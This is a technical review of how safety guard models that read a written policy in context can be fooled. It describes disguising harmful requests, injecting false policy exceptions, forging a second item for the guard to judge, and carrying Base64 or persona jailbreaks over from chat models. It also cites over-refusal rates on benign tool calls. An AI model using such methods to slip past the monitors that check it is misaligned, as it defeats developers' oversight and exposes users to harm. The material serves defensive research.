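# Adversarial attacks on guard models that read their safety policy in context

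## How policy-conditioned guards work and what attackers control

A guard model, or guard, is a language model that judges whether text is unsafe, and an application uses that verdict to pass or block the text. Companies put guards around chatbots and AI agents because the main model sometimes complies with requests it should refuse. Many guards learn one list of harms during training. A policy-conditioned guard instead reads a policy written by the developer along with the content, and judges whether the content breaks that policy. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the guard.

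Reading the policy in context is convenient, but it may make a guard easier to fool than one with a fixed list. The policy and the text under review are both ordinary language and arrive in one input, so an attacker can disguise the harm but can also try to interfere with the rules. Whether this makes the guard easier to fool is an empirical question, and much depends on how each guard takes in its policy, its question and its content.

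### Where the guard stands

An application can have the guard check a user's message before the chat model sees it and check the chat model's reply before the user sees it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first guard in a series from Meta, treats these as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and AI systems mostly supply it. In the paper's example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, but the chatbot's advice to steal one from a zoo falls under criminal planning.

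Agents use tools to take actions such as sending an email, editing a database record or issuing a refund. In this setting, the guard inspects each call the agent proposes before it runs. One such guard is Policy-Guard in *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational attacks on tool-using agents. It receives the raw policy, the full dialogue, the agent's earlier observations and the proposed call, plus an advisory checklist for each tool. Depending on the assistant it supervised, it blocked 20.7% to 57.5% of adversarial calls that would have changed something, and 18.4% to 38.3% of the benign ones. Blocking benign calls is a form of over-refusal, the term for flagging harmless content.

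The timing of a block matters more for tool calls than for chat. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which trains a guard to judge an agent's proposed calls against a policy, still scores an attack as successful if the guard blocks only after the attack has succeeded. The application also needs a rule for when the guard returns no usable verdict. In one run of *TACT-Bench*, Policy-Guard failed open 22 times, meaning the call went ahead unchecked.

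A guard rarely works alone. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that flag content in a risky domain such as biology for a slower reasoning model to review. Sometimes this review runs while the conversation continues and intervenes late. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute.

### Llama Guard: a category list in the prompt

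Meta released the original Llama Guard in December 2023 as a fine-tuned version of its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Its input has four parts. The first is a set of guidelines that lists numbered harm categories and describes plainly what each one forbids and allows. The second is an instruction that specifies whether to judge the user or the AI agent. The third is the conversation, and the fourth is a description of the output format. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories on the next. The verdict is the answer's first token (the unit of text that a language model reads and writes), so its probability also serves as a score.

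The current version, the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, keeps this layout. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows tags that mark where the category list and the conversation begin and end. Meta says these tags are normal text, not special tokens, which are reserved symbols that mark structure in a model's input. The prompt must omit the agent's reply when the guard judges a user's message, but must include both when it judges the reply, because the user's message supplies context.

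A developer can rewrite the category list in Llama Guard's prompt. Inan and colleagues taught the model to judge by whatever list it is given by altering its training examples in two ways. In some examples, they deleted categories that the content did not violate and kept the label. In others, they deleted every category that the content did violate and changed the label to "safe". On a moderation test set from OpenAI, replacing Llama Guard's own categories with OpenAI's helped slightly, raising the area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872.

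It helps less when the new categories lie far from ordinary moderation. In the Hugging Face thread *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, the user celmore25 described a bank's rule against discussing its competitors. The guard kept marking a message that named one as safe. A reply from Meta's Llama organisation acknowledged that generalisation to such categories could be limited. In its experiments, the "unsafe" score was 0.020 with the original prompt, 0.148 with a fuller description that named the rivals, and 0.202 with an explanatory note at the end of the conversation, all well below 0.5. The note was in the conversation, not the policy, and Meta's staff suggested it because text placed there moves the score.

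Developers of other guards tend to classify Llama Guard as a fixed-list guard. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls it "prebaked", and *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama Guard 4 as a model whose makers did not intend users to modify its policy at run time. The two sources disagree about Google's ShieldGemma, which OpenAI lists as prebaked and Calvi and colleagues list as adaptive. Training and normal use are therefore a better basis for classifying a guard than the presence of a policy slot. A fixed-taxonomy guard is one trained on, and normally used with, one set list of harm categories. Llama Guard fits this definition, although a developer could change the list in its prompt.

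### gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning over a policy in the system role

Chat models receive their input as a series of messages, each with a role. The application's operator supplies the system and developer messages, and its user supplies the user message. The separation between them is called the role boundary. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI tells developers to put the policy in the system message and the content to be classified in the user message, so the role boundary separates the two.

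The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives its verdict in the format the policy specifies, such as a single digit, a structured record with the number of the violated rule, or that record plus a short rationale. OpenAI recommends dividing the policy into four sections (instructions, definitions, criteria, examples) and finds that 400 to 600 tokens is about the best length, though policies of about 10,000 tokens still give reasonable output. A developer can put several policies into one prompt, but this slightly reduces accuracy.

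OpenAI explains that a conventional classifier is never given the policy itself. Human labellers apply the policy to thousands of examples, and the classifier infers the boundary from their labels. By contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy in context. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the model on examples of conflicting messages to follow the system message over the developer message, and the developer message over the user message. OpenAI tested the result in chat use, not in classification. In the recommended set-up, this ranking favours the policy over the content under review, which has the lowest rank and, strictly speaking, should not be treated as instructions at all.

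### Shieldstral: instruction, query and document

The French company Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text. Its fixed system message tells the model to judge a document against a query and an instruction, and to answer only yes or no. Everything that varies goes into the user message. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* divides this message into three labelled fields. The instruction sets the context and the strictness, for instance by stating that the model is reviewing posts for a regulated financial platform. The query is one yes/no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence. The document is the content to judge.

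The policy here is the instruction and the query together. It shares a single message with the untrusted document, so no role boundary separates the two. Mistral's example code joins the three fields into one string, with plain-text labels between them.

Shieldstral writes no reasoning. It computes a number for each possible next token, and the software reads off only the numbers for "yes" and "no", written $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$. The safety score is

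$$s = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(z_{\text{yes}}) + \exp(z_{\text{no}})}$$

and the guard flags the document when $s$ exceeds 0.5. The name "safety score" is a little misleading, since a high value means that the document breaks the policy.

Suppose $z_{\text{yes}} = 2$ and $z_{\text{no}} = 1$. Then $\exp(2) \approx 7.39$ and $\exp(1) \approx 2.72$, so the score is $7.39 / 10.11 \approx 0.73$ and the guard flags the document. If the author rewrites the document so that $z_{\text{yes}}$ drops to 0.5 while $z_{\text{no}}$ stays at 1, the score becomes $1.65 / 4.37 \approx 0.38$ and the guard clears it.

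The score depends only on the difference between $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $\exp(z_{\text{yes}})$ gives $s = 1/(1 + \exp(-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})))$, so at a threshold of 0.5 the guard flags the document when "yes" beats "no". At 0.3 it flags the document even when "yes" trails by up to 0.85, and at 0.7 it does so only when "yes" leads by more than 0.85. Mistral gives the example of a request for a scary story about man-eating monsters, judged for a children's educational platform. The request scores 0.531, so the guard flags it at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 but not at 0.7. At that score "yes" leads by only about 0.12, so a slight rewording could plausibly change the verdict at the default threshold.

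### One document under several policies

A "safe" verdict from a policy-conditioned guard means only that the content does not break the policy supplied. Mistral tests Shieldstral on a message in which the writer calls someone an idiot and warns that they will get what is coming to them, using three different queries with the same instruction. Shieldstral returns 0.007 for hate speech against a protected group and clears the message. It returns 0.998 for harassment and 0.798 for threats of violence. All three verdicts are defensible because the message insults a person without attacking a protected group.

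Calvi and colleagues built a benchmark to test this property. Each item pairs a text that matches a query with another harmful text from a neighbouring category. If the query is about physical harm, the correct answer for a description of a kidnapping is no, so a guard that detects harm of any kind without distinguishing categories fails. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 score of 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3% (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100% is perfect). This is Mistral's own test, but a rival's model scored higher, which gives the test some credibility. Both models seem to apply the policy they receive.

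The feature is useful because platforms need different rules. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) observes that the same content can be appropriate in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. In OpenAI's example, a video game forum may want to label posts about cheating in the game, which no general list of harms would cover. Even Llama Guard is trained to follow the list it is given, so if criminal planning is removed, the advice to steal a tiger is labeled "safe", provided that no other category covers it.

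A guard that reads its policy in context can reach a wrong verdict by misjudging the content, as any classifier can, or by judging the content accurately against rules that the developer never wrote.

### What the attacker controls, knows and sees

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal against a guard is to get it to clear an item that breaks the policy.

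The attacker writes only the content slot, the part of the guard's input that holds the untrusted text under review. This slot is the user message in gpt-oss-safeguard, the document field in Shieldstral and the conversation in Llama Guard. The developer controls the policy, the output instructions, the threshold and the model's weights. Vassilev, in slides on NIST's taxonomy, lists query access and control over training data, model and source code among the capabilities an attacker might have. Only query access matters here, and not every attacker has it.

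How directly an attacker controls the text in the slot depends on where the guard is placed. If the guard checks inputs to a chat model, the attacker writes the text. If it checks the chat model's replies, the attacker has to get that model to produce text that will also pass the guard. If it checks an agent, the text can include the results of earlier tool calls, such as web pages or emails, which may come from someone who never interacted with the agent.

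According to SC Media's summary, security researchers commonly distinguish between white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of a system, gray-box attackers, who have partial knowledge, and black-box attackers, who have little or none. Policy-conditioned guards don't fit neatly into these categories because an attacker may know the model but not the policy, or the policy but not the model. Anyone can download the weights of Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral. The policy may be private or public. Meta prints Llama Guard's default categories in its documentation, and OpenAI distributes a set of teen-safety policies that developers can use unchanged. An attacker who does not know the policy can still guess at it from a site's published rules and test attacks on a private copy of the guard, so a secret policy gives less protection than a secret model would.

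The attacker may also learn something from each attempt:

- If the guard only writes to a log for later review, the attacker sees nothing.
- If the application blocks the message, the attacker learns the verdict. The signal can be noisy, because a refusal may come from the chat model and not from the guard.
- If the application returns the score, the attacker learns much more. A rewrite that takes a Shieldstral score from 0.95 to 0.70 leaves the verdict unchanged, yet it shows that the rewrite helped.

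The software around the model decides which of these applies. For example, Llama Guard can supply a score, but the wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents in *Llama Guard* doesn't return one. gpt-oss-safeguard also produces a chain of reasoning. In the model card, OpenAI reserves this reasoning for developers and safety practitioners. An application that showed it to users would let attackers see why each attempt failed.

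### Disguise, redefinition and forgery

Attacks through the content slot take three routes, which differ in what the guard gets wrong.

An attacker can disguise the harm without changing the policy or the question. The attacker rewords the request, encodes it or wraps it in a story until the guard no longer recognises a violation. Transferred jailbreaks often work this way. These are prompts written to make a chat model comply that also get past a guard, even if their author wasn't targeting the guard. Attackers can use disguise against any guard, including conventional classifiers that never see a policy.

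In a policy redefinition attack, text in the content slot claims that the rules, categories or exceptions differ from those in the supplied policy. The attacker doesn't need to disguise the harmful request. If the attack succeeds, the guard interprets the request correctly but classifies it under the attacker's rules.

A forged task imitates the guard's input format and gives the guard a second question or document to judge. For example, the real content might be a request for help with a crime, and the planted document a harmless remark about the weather. A guard that grades the remark will answer "safe", which is correct for the remark but not for the request. This switch from the real content to the planted document is called target rebinding. Attackers can imitate the format of Llama Guard and Shieldstral because both mark their sections with plain text that anybody can type. gpt-oss-safeguard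 keeps the policy in a separate message, but an attacker can still put text in the user message that looks like a policy or a new item to judge.

Redefinition and forgery are both forms of prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model should treat as data. Inan and colleagues warned in 2023 that Llama Guard, like any language model, might be susceptible to it.

Real attacks often combine these routes, which makes experiments harder to interpret. If a long jailbreak gets past a policy-conditioned guard, the verdict alone doesn't show whether the guard missed the harmful request in the surrounding text or applied a false claim about its policy. An experiment can separate these explanations by keeping the request verbatim and adding either the false claim or neutral text of the same length. A difference in verdicts then points to the claim.

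### Bypass rate and clean miss rate

A guard's clean miss rate is the share of harmful items that it clears when there is no attack. If a guard flags 100 of 200 harmful items, its clean miss rate is 50%. The bypass rate is the share of those flagged items that the guard clears once an attack is added. If every item is attacked and the guard clears 60 of the 100 it had flagged, the bypass rate is 60%. Total misses are then the 100 items that the guard never caught plus those 60, or 160 of 200 (80%).

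Writing $m$ for the clean miss rate and $b$ for the bypass rate, the share of harmful items that get through under attack is

$$m + (1 - m)\,b$$

and with $m = 0.5$ and $b = 0.6$ this gives 0.8 again. Neither figure will do on its own, as a comparison with two more imaginary guards makes plain.

| Guard | Flagged with no attack, of 200 | Clean miss rate | Lost to the attack | Bypass rate | Total misses under attack |
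|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% | 60 | 60% | 80% |
| B | 180 | 10% | 108 | 60% | 64% |
| C | 50 | 75% | 10 | 20% | 80% |

Guards A and B have the same bypass rate, but B lets far less through. Guard C has by far the lowest bypass rate, probably because the few items it catches are blatant, but it catches so little even without an attack that it is no better in practice than A. Someone who looked only at total misses would wrongly conclude that A and C are equally easy to attack. The bypass rate measures the effect of the attack, and the clean miss rate measures how good the guard was beforehand.

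Real guards miss enough unaltered harmful requests for this to matter. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 misses 43% of them, Llama Guard 4 misses 38% and the smallest Llama Guard 3 misses 32%, though the paper presents a competing guard and so has an interest in the outcome. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a bypass rate on that test would describe only the 57% of harmful requests that the model catches when they are unaltered.

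The formula also assumes that an item missed without an attack stays missed with one, but clumsy obfuscation can make a request look suspicious when it would otherwise have passed. In the same comparison, miss rates are lower on the portion with augmented requests, at 38%, 16% and 27% for the same three models. The two portions may not contain matching requests, so the drop doesn't show what happened to individual items, but it is a good reason to count total misses directly instead of calculating them.

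As Llama Guard 4 improved from 38% to 16%, its false alarms rose from 7% to 24% of harmless requests. A guard can lower both its clean miss rate and its bypass rate by flagging more messages of every kind, and both rates would be zero if it flagged every message.

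## Why an in-context policy could widen the attack surface

A policy-conditioned guard takes a policy $p$ and content $c$ and returns a verdict $g(p, c)$. Developers train the guard to change its verdict when they change $p$. A fixed-taxonomy guard normally receives the same $p$ every time, so only $c$ varies.

The model inside the guard, however, receives one input. A template $T$ joins the policy and the content into a single sequence of tokens, and the model computes a function $f$ of that sequence:

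$$g(p, c) = f(T(p, c))$$

An attacker who writes $c$ therefore writes part of the sequence that carries the policy. If that text reads like policy, for example by describing an exception that covers the request, the model may treat it as policy. To avoid this mistake, the model must track where each passage came from. In Shieldstral's format, the developer's fields come before the document, so a careful person could treat everything after the first document label as untrusted, whatever labels appeared later. A language model has to learn that rule from examples and may learn a looser one.

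### Two separate claims

This argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, the shared-stream claim, is that mixing trusted and untrusted text in one token sequence is dangerous in itself. This claim applies to every guard that runs on a prompt, including Llama Guard with Meta's default categories, because an attacker can imitate the text that surrounds the conversation. Conventional classifiers that receive only the content are an exception, because they have no trusted text to imitate.

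The narrower policy-sensitivity claim is that training a guard to follow whatever policy it receives also makes it respond to policy text outside the part of the prompt reserved for the policy. Only policy-conditioned guards face this danger, because a guard that has memorized one list of rules and barely reads the copy in its prompt is little affected by text claiming that the list has changed.

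Researchers could test these claims by attacking two guards of similar size and accuracy, one with a fixed taxonomy and one that reads its policy in context. If only the shared-stream claim is true, the same injected text should make both guards pass about the same share of the items they had flagged. If the policy-sensitivity claim is also true, false statements about the rules should make the guard that reads its policy pass a larger share than the other guard, but neutral text of the same length should not.

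A successful forged task is weak evidence of policy sensitivity, because the guard can apply its usual question to the planted document without accepting a new rule. Forged tasks got past guards of both kinds in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026), which fits the shared-stream claim.

Comparing two existing guards is an imprecise test because they differ in training data, size and input format. It would be cleaner to train two copies of one model on the same content, one with many policies and one with a single policy, and then attack both in the same way.

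### How Shieldstral learns to depend on its query

Calvi and colleagues deliberately trained Shieldstral to be sensitive to its policy. Many of its roughly 54.1 million training examples repeat the same content with a different question. A harmful text is paired with questions about whether it is unsafe, whether it belongs to the category it violates and, where it applies, whether it targets a particular group, and the correct answer to each is yes. The same text is also paired with questions about categories it does not violate and groups it does not target, for which the correct answer is no.

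Another 4.4 million examples cover finer distinctions between categories. A language model receives a safe text and two neighbouring categories. It rewrites the text to violate one category but not the other, and writes a question about each. In one example, the rewritten text encourages someone to set a building on fire while the people inside are asleep. The label is yes for the question about physical violence and no for the question about the neighbouring category.

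The arithmetic of the training loss shows why such pairs work. Suppose the guard ignores the question and gives the text the same score $s$ both times. Its cross-entropy loss on the pair is

$$-\ln s - \ln(1 - s)$$

which is smallest at $s = 0.5$, where it equals about 1.39. A guard that reads the question and scores 0.99 for the matching one and 0.01 for the other has a loss of about 0.02. No amount of skill at recognising harm will close that gap, because the text is identical in both examples. Only the question can.

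Calvi and colleagues measured the effect on a validation set of policy categories designed separately from the training categories. Before any safety training, the base model never predicted a violation, so its F1 score was 0%. Training on public datasets, including the mismatched questions, raised F1 to 61.1%. The generated pairs raised it to 84.4% and raised recall (the share of violations the guard catches) from 46.0% to 95.0%.

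Two other parts of the recipe make the guard more dependent on wording. The instruction field describes the standard as strict, moderate or lenient, to match how strictly each source dataset was labeled, so the guard learns to flag less when the instruction sounds lenient. Mistral also blended in a general instruction-following model at a weight of 10%. Blending it into the version trained only on public data raised F1 from 61.1% to 65.3%, and the paper attributes the gain to instruction-following ability that carried over. Prompt injection exploits the same ability, although the paper doesn't examine whether the blend made injection easier.

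In the format the paper describes, the policy always sits in its own fields and the document holds the content. Most such examples would fit equally well whether the guard followed the question in the query field or any text that reads like a safety question. The labels distinguish between these rules only when a document contains policy-like text that the guard must ignore to answer correctly. Shieldstral's sources include jailbreak-detection datasets, and its training categories include prompt injection, so some documents probably contain instructions that the guard has to treat as data. As a side effect, that could teach it to keep some track of which field an instruction comes from.

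Llama Guard received less of the same training. Inan and colleagues deleted violated categories and relabelled the example "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers between examples so that the model couldn't memorise which number meant which harm. They had 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and used about three quarters of them for training. Guards therefore vary in how sensitive they are to the policy, and the claim predicts that Llama Guard should be more vulnerable to false rules than a guard trained on one unchanging list, but less vulnerable than Shieldstral.

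### Whether language models track where text comes from

Researchers have studied source tracking mostly in chat models and agents. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines the problem by treating a language model as a function with an instruction argument and a data argument, placing the same probe string in each, and measuring how differently the model behaves. A model that merely concatenates its two arguments separates them poorly. According to *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026), no model evaluated in the 2024 benchmark achieved high separation, and neither prompt wording nor fine-tuning closed much of the gap.

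The same idea can be used to test guards with a sentence that states an exception to the rules. When the developer adds the sentence to the policy, the guard should flag fewer of the items the exception covers, say 20% instead of 90%. When an attacker adds it to the content instead, the guard should still flag 90%. If it flags only 75%, the attacker's sentence has about a fifth of the effect of the developer's (a drop of 15 points compared with 70). If the policy-sensitivity claim is right, guards that respond more to the sentence in the policy will also respond more to it in the content.

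Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked at whether the models internally track where text comes from. They wrapped identical passages of web text in tags for five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's reasoning and its reply. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's activations. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

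They then applied the probe to text whose style and tag disagreed. Across four models, the probe gave text that sounded like a user but carried a tool tag a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. Style therefore moved the activations more than the tag did, along the direction that the tag was supposed to control.

The probe readings also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent through a web page, the success rate rose from 2% for the injected commands with the lowest readings as user text to 70% for those with the highest. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues rephrased injected text to remove its characteristic style but kept its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

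Two of the four models were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI fine-tuned to make gpt-oss-safeguard. If the guards inherited this trait, a policy in the system message would be less secure than the role boundary suggests. Written policies have a recognisable style, with numbered rules, definitions and exceptions, and an attacker can copy it. Ye and colleagues also found that the models represented text less strongly as system text the later it came in the input, and that inserting system tags made no difference. This would be a concern for long policies. But they didn't test any guards, and OpenAI's further training may have changed how these models represent roles.

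Pant and colleagues make a stronger claim, that models of this kind cannot prevent prompt injection perfectly. Their proof begins with the difficulty of telling trusted from untrusted text by looking at a model's internal representations. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 when the two distributions are identical to 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time. The next step in the proof is that the positions that produce the output must take in the untrusted text, since otherwise the model could not respond to it. The last step is that any message can be reworded or encoded in an enormous number of ways, and training covers only some of them, so good behaviour on the training set does not guarantee good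 behaviour on the rest.

Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that decisions such as refusals depend only on what untrusted text means and not on how it is encoded. This is less damaging to guards than it sounds, because the proof assumes that trusted and untrusted text overlap inside the model, and the supporting measurements can't establish that overlap. They show a difference between system prompts and user messages in one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but these two kinds of text differ in far more than their source.

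The step about training coverage also applies to a conventional classifier, which reads no policy but can still fail on an encoding absent from its training data. The theorem applies better to disguised content than to policy redefinition, because it concerns different encodings of the same content, while a false claim about the rules adds new content. Ruling out perfect prevention also doesn't show how often attacks succeed. In the paper's small test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct refused all five injected requests, though the wording of their replies changed.

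The theorem does not apply to designs that separate trusted and untrusted text by construction. *ASIDE* (2025) moves toward such a design by applying a fixed rotation to the embedding of each data token, the vector that represents the token inside the model. The same word therefore enters the model differently as data and as an instruction. The method requires data to be identified in advance. This suits a guard well, because the application fills the content slot itself and can always mark where the content begins and ends.

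### What developers report about their own guards

Developers have published little evidence on this. The Llama Guard paper warns of prompt injection but, as Kanwat points out, doesn't describe what such an attack on a guard would look like. The Shieldstral paper reports no injection test, and its adaptability benchmark leaves out jailbreaks and prompt injection because external benchmarks cover them. But a guard that can recognise prompt injection as a type of harmful content may still obey an injected instruction when its query is about something else.

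OpenAI published more figures than the others. To measure how well its guards follow policies, it gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% with 120 billion parameters and 43.6% with 20 billion. OpenAI built these from its gpt-oss models, which scored 32.5% and 32.1%. Its general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and its internal guard, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%. Under this scoring rule, all of these scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 44% of the time.

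The training therefore made the models markedly better at applying written policies. OpenAI also measured how well the models gave priority to higher-ranked messages. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy, after a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues that proposed training models to follow the more privileged message when two conflict. In the hijacking test, the system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and a user message is meant to make the model say it anyway. In the phrase and password tests, the model must not output a certain phrase or reveal a password, and user messages are meant to trick it into doing so.

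| Test (a higher score means more resistance) | 120b parent (gpt-oss) | 120b guard | 20b parent (gpt-oss) | 20b guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection hijacking | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Phrase protection, system message | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Phrase protection, developer message | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| System prompt extraction | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
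| Password protection, system message | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| Password protection, developer message | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |

(For the phrase and password tests, OpenAI's own table heads two columns "gpt-oss-safeguard-120b". The order of the columns shows that the last one is the 20b model.)

Both guards did worse than their parent models on every test in which a user message tried to make them produce forbidden words. The largest drop, from 0.661 to 0.439, was for the 20b model protecting a phrase named in the developer message. Both guards kept secrets about as well as their parent models, and the 120b guard was much better at withholding its system prompt. Someone attacking a guard usually wants it to output a particular verdict, which is more like making it produce forbidden words than making it reveal a secret.

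The models got better at following policies and easier to steer from the user message, which is roughly what we would expect if the policy-sensitivity claim were true. This is still weak evidence for the claim. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, where the model had no policy to apply and no content to classify. Fine-tuning on any narrow task might weaken earlier training in the same way, and OpenAI reports no comparison model fine-tuned for classification without written policies. OpenAI had also trained the guards on examples of conflicting messages, which should have raised these scores. It acknowledges that the guards tend to underperform their parent models and says more research is needed to explain why.

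In the recommended set-up, the user message holds the content under review, which may well be hostile, so the guard relies on the instruction hierarchy whenever that content contains instructions. OpenAI considers the hierarchy less important for these models because it does not recommend using them to talk to end users, but that seems too relaxed given what the user message can contain.

The jailbreak results show a similar split by size. The 120b guard matched or slightly beat its parent in all four harm categories. The 20b guard did worse than its parent in all four, and on prompts about non-violent crime its score fell from 0.960 to 0.916, so the share of unsafe replies roughly doubled, from 4.0% to 8.4%. These scores, too, describe the guards as chatbots, because they measure whether a model writes something harmful in response to a jailbreak. A model could do that and still flag the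 same jailbreak when told to classify it.

### How a written policy might help the defender

A written policy also lets defenders respond quickly. An operator who notices a new way of disguising requests can add a rule or an example within minutes, whereas with a fixed-taxonomy guard, someone has to collect examples and retrain the model. This is useful against disguise, where the guard has failed to recognise a violation and a better description may help. It is less useful against injection, because the new rule joins the same token stream as the attack. Kanwat found that adding a warning about injected instructions to the policy didn't stop forged tasks. The operator also has to notice the attack first, which is difficult when the guard wrongly reports no violation.

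The operator can also keep the policy private, so an attacker who wants to invent a plausible exception has to guess the rules. How much this helps depends on how closely a false claim must match the real policy. A forged task can work without a close match, since Kanwat got past Shieldstral without knowing its query.

Another objection is that guards may not follow their policies closely enough for the danger to arise. A guard might rely on a familiar category name such as "violence" and make little use of the definition beneath it, in which case an attacker's false definition would have little effect.

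Some evidence for this comes from typed decision models, which choose from a declared set of options, each with a short name and a definition. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions of the two options in 1,200 yes/no questions and changed nothing else. The input stated the new definitions, so a model that followed them would choose the same definition as before and return the other name. When the options were named "yes" and "no", an open-weight model called Laya chose a different definition 76.9% of the time, mostly because it kept returning the same name. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, fell from 87.2% to 28.4%. When the options were named "0" and "1", it chose a different definition only 6.5% of the time.

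The effect was smaller but still clear in Jev, a commercial model, at 32.5% with "yes" and "no" compared with 2.1% with "0" and "1". Random strings worked about as well as digits, which suggests that the effect comes from the meaning a name already has. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) found a related effect on a task where only the definitions contained the rule. Most of the models it compared, including the general-purpose language model Qwen2.5-7B, were less accurate when the options had meaningful names than when they were called A and B. One model, VON, was an exception.

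These results apply to guards only by analogy, because none of the models is a guard and the names in the experiments are possible answers, not categories in a policy. Shieldstral's high score on neighbouring categories doesn't show whether a guard would follow a definition that departs from common usage, because its benchmark uses categories such as physical harm and kidnapping in their ordinary senses. The bank's rule that Llama Guard should flag mentions of its competitors is closer to a real test, since it has no familiar category name, and the guard barely responded to it.

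If guards do rely on names in this way, they are partly protected from false definitions, but they also follow the developer's own definitions less closely. Sun and colleagues suggest using neutral option names, or training with randomised names, so that the model has to read the definitions, though they tested neither as a remedy. The policy-sensitivity claim implies that a guard trained to follow a developer's unusual definition of "violence" might also follow one that appears in a user's message.

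## Jailbreaks that carry over from chat models to guards

Jailbreaks transferred from chat models usually disguise the request and leave the policy unchanged, so they threaten both fixed-taxonomy and policy-conditioned guards. Any risk from reading the policy in context adds to the risk from these attacks.

### Why a jailbreak might carry over

One possible reason jailbreaks carry over is that guards such as Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are built from general-purpose models, so wording that misleads the original model might also mislead the guard. However, in *Red-TTT* (2026), an automated attack gained about as much against a guard from the chat model's own family as against guards from two other families, although it adapted to each guard during the attack.

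Guards and chat models may also have the same gaps in their safety training. *DecipherGuard* (2025) attributes part of Llama Guard's weakness to such a gap, saying that Inan and colleagues had no jailbreaks in their training data. Newer datasets do include them. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that all three of its main evaluation datasets contain jailbreak prompts, and one of them, WildGuardMix, also supplies training data. Training on jailbreaks should make guards stronger, but it also makes them harder to test, since a guard may catch a public jailbreak only because it was trained on a very similar one.

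Some disguised requests give any reader little evidence of harmful intent. Either an auditor or a saboteur could ask how a factory detects tampering with its machines, and better safety training won't help a model tell them apart if nothing in the text indicates who is asking.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) includes one of the few comparisons of plain and disguised requests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard flagged 72% of unsafe prompts in plain form, 50% under a role-play template, 20% under a disguise based on computer code, and 12% in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. If the underlying requests were the same each time, we can calculate a minimum bypass rate, the share of requests flagged in plain form that the guard missed when they were disguised. Of every 72 requests flagged in plain form, the guard flagged at most 12 in Base64, so it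 missed at least 60, or 83%. The bypass rate was at least 72% for the code disguise and 31% for the role-play template.

### Why it might not

A jailbreak works on a chat model by getting it to start a helpful answer, but a guard produces a short verdict. Asking the model to adopt a persona with no restrictions, for example, gives the guard no particular reason to answer "safe". The attacker also has to beat both models with one prompt. As *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) stresses, a prompt that passes a filter still has to elicit something harmful, and rewording it to get past the guard may spoil its effect on the chat model.

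The disguise can also make an attack easier to detect. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often several guards flagged either a jailbreak or the reply to it. Llama Guard 4 caught every Base64 item but only 49% of the items that used one well-known persona template. Prompt Guard, a small input classifier from Meta, caught every item with that template but none in Base64.

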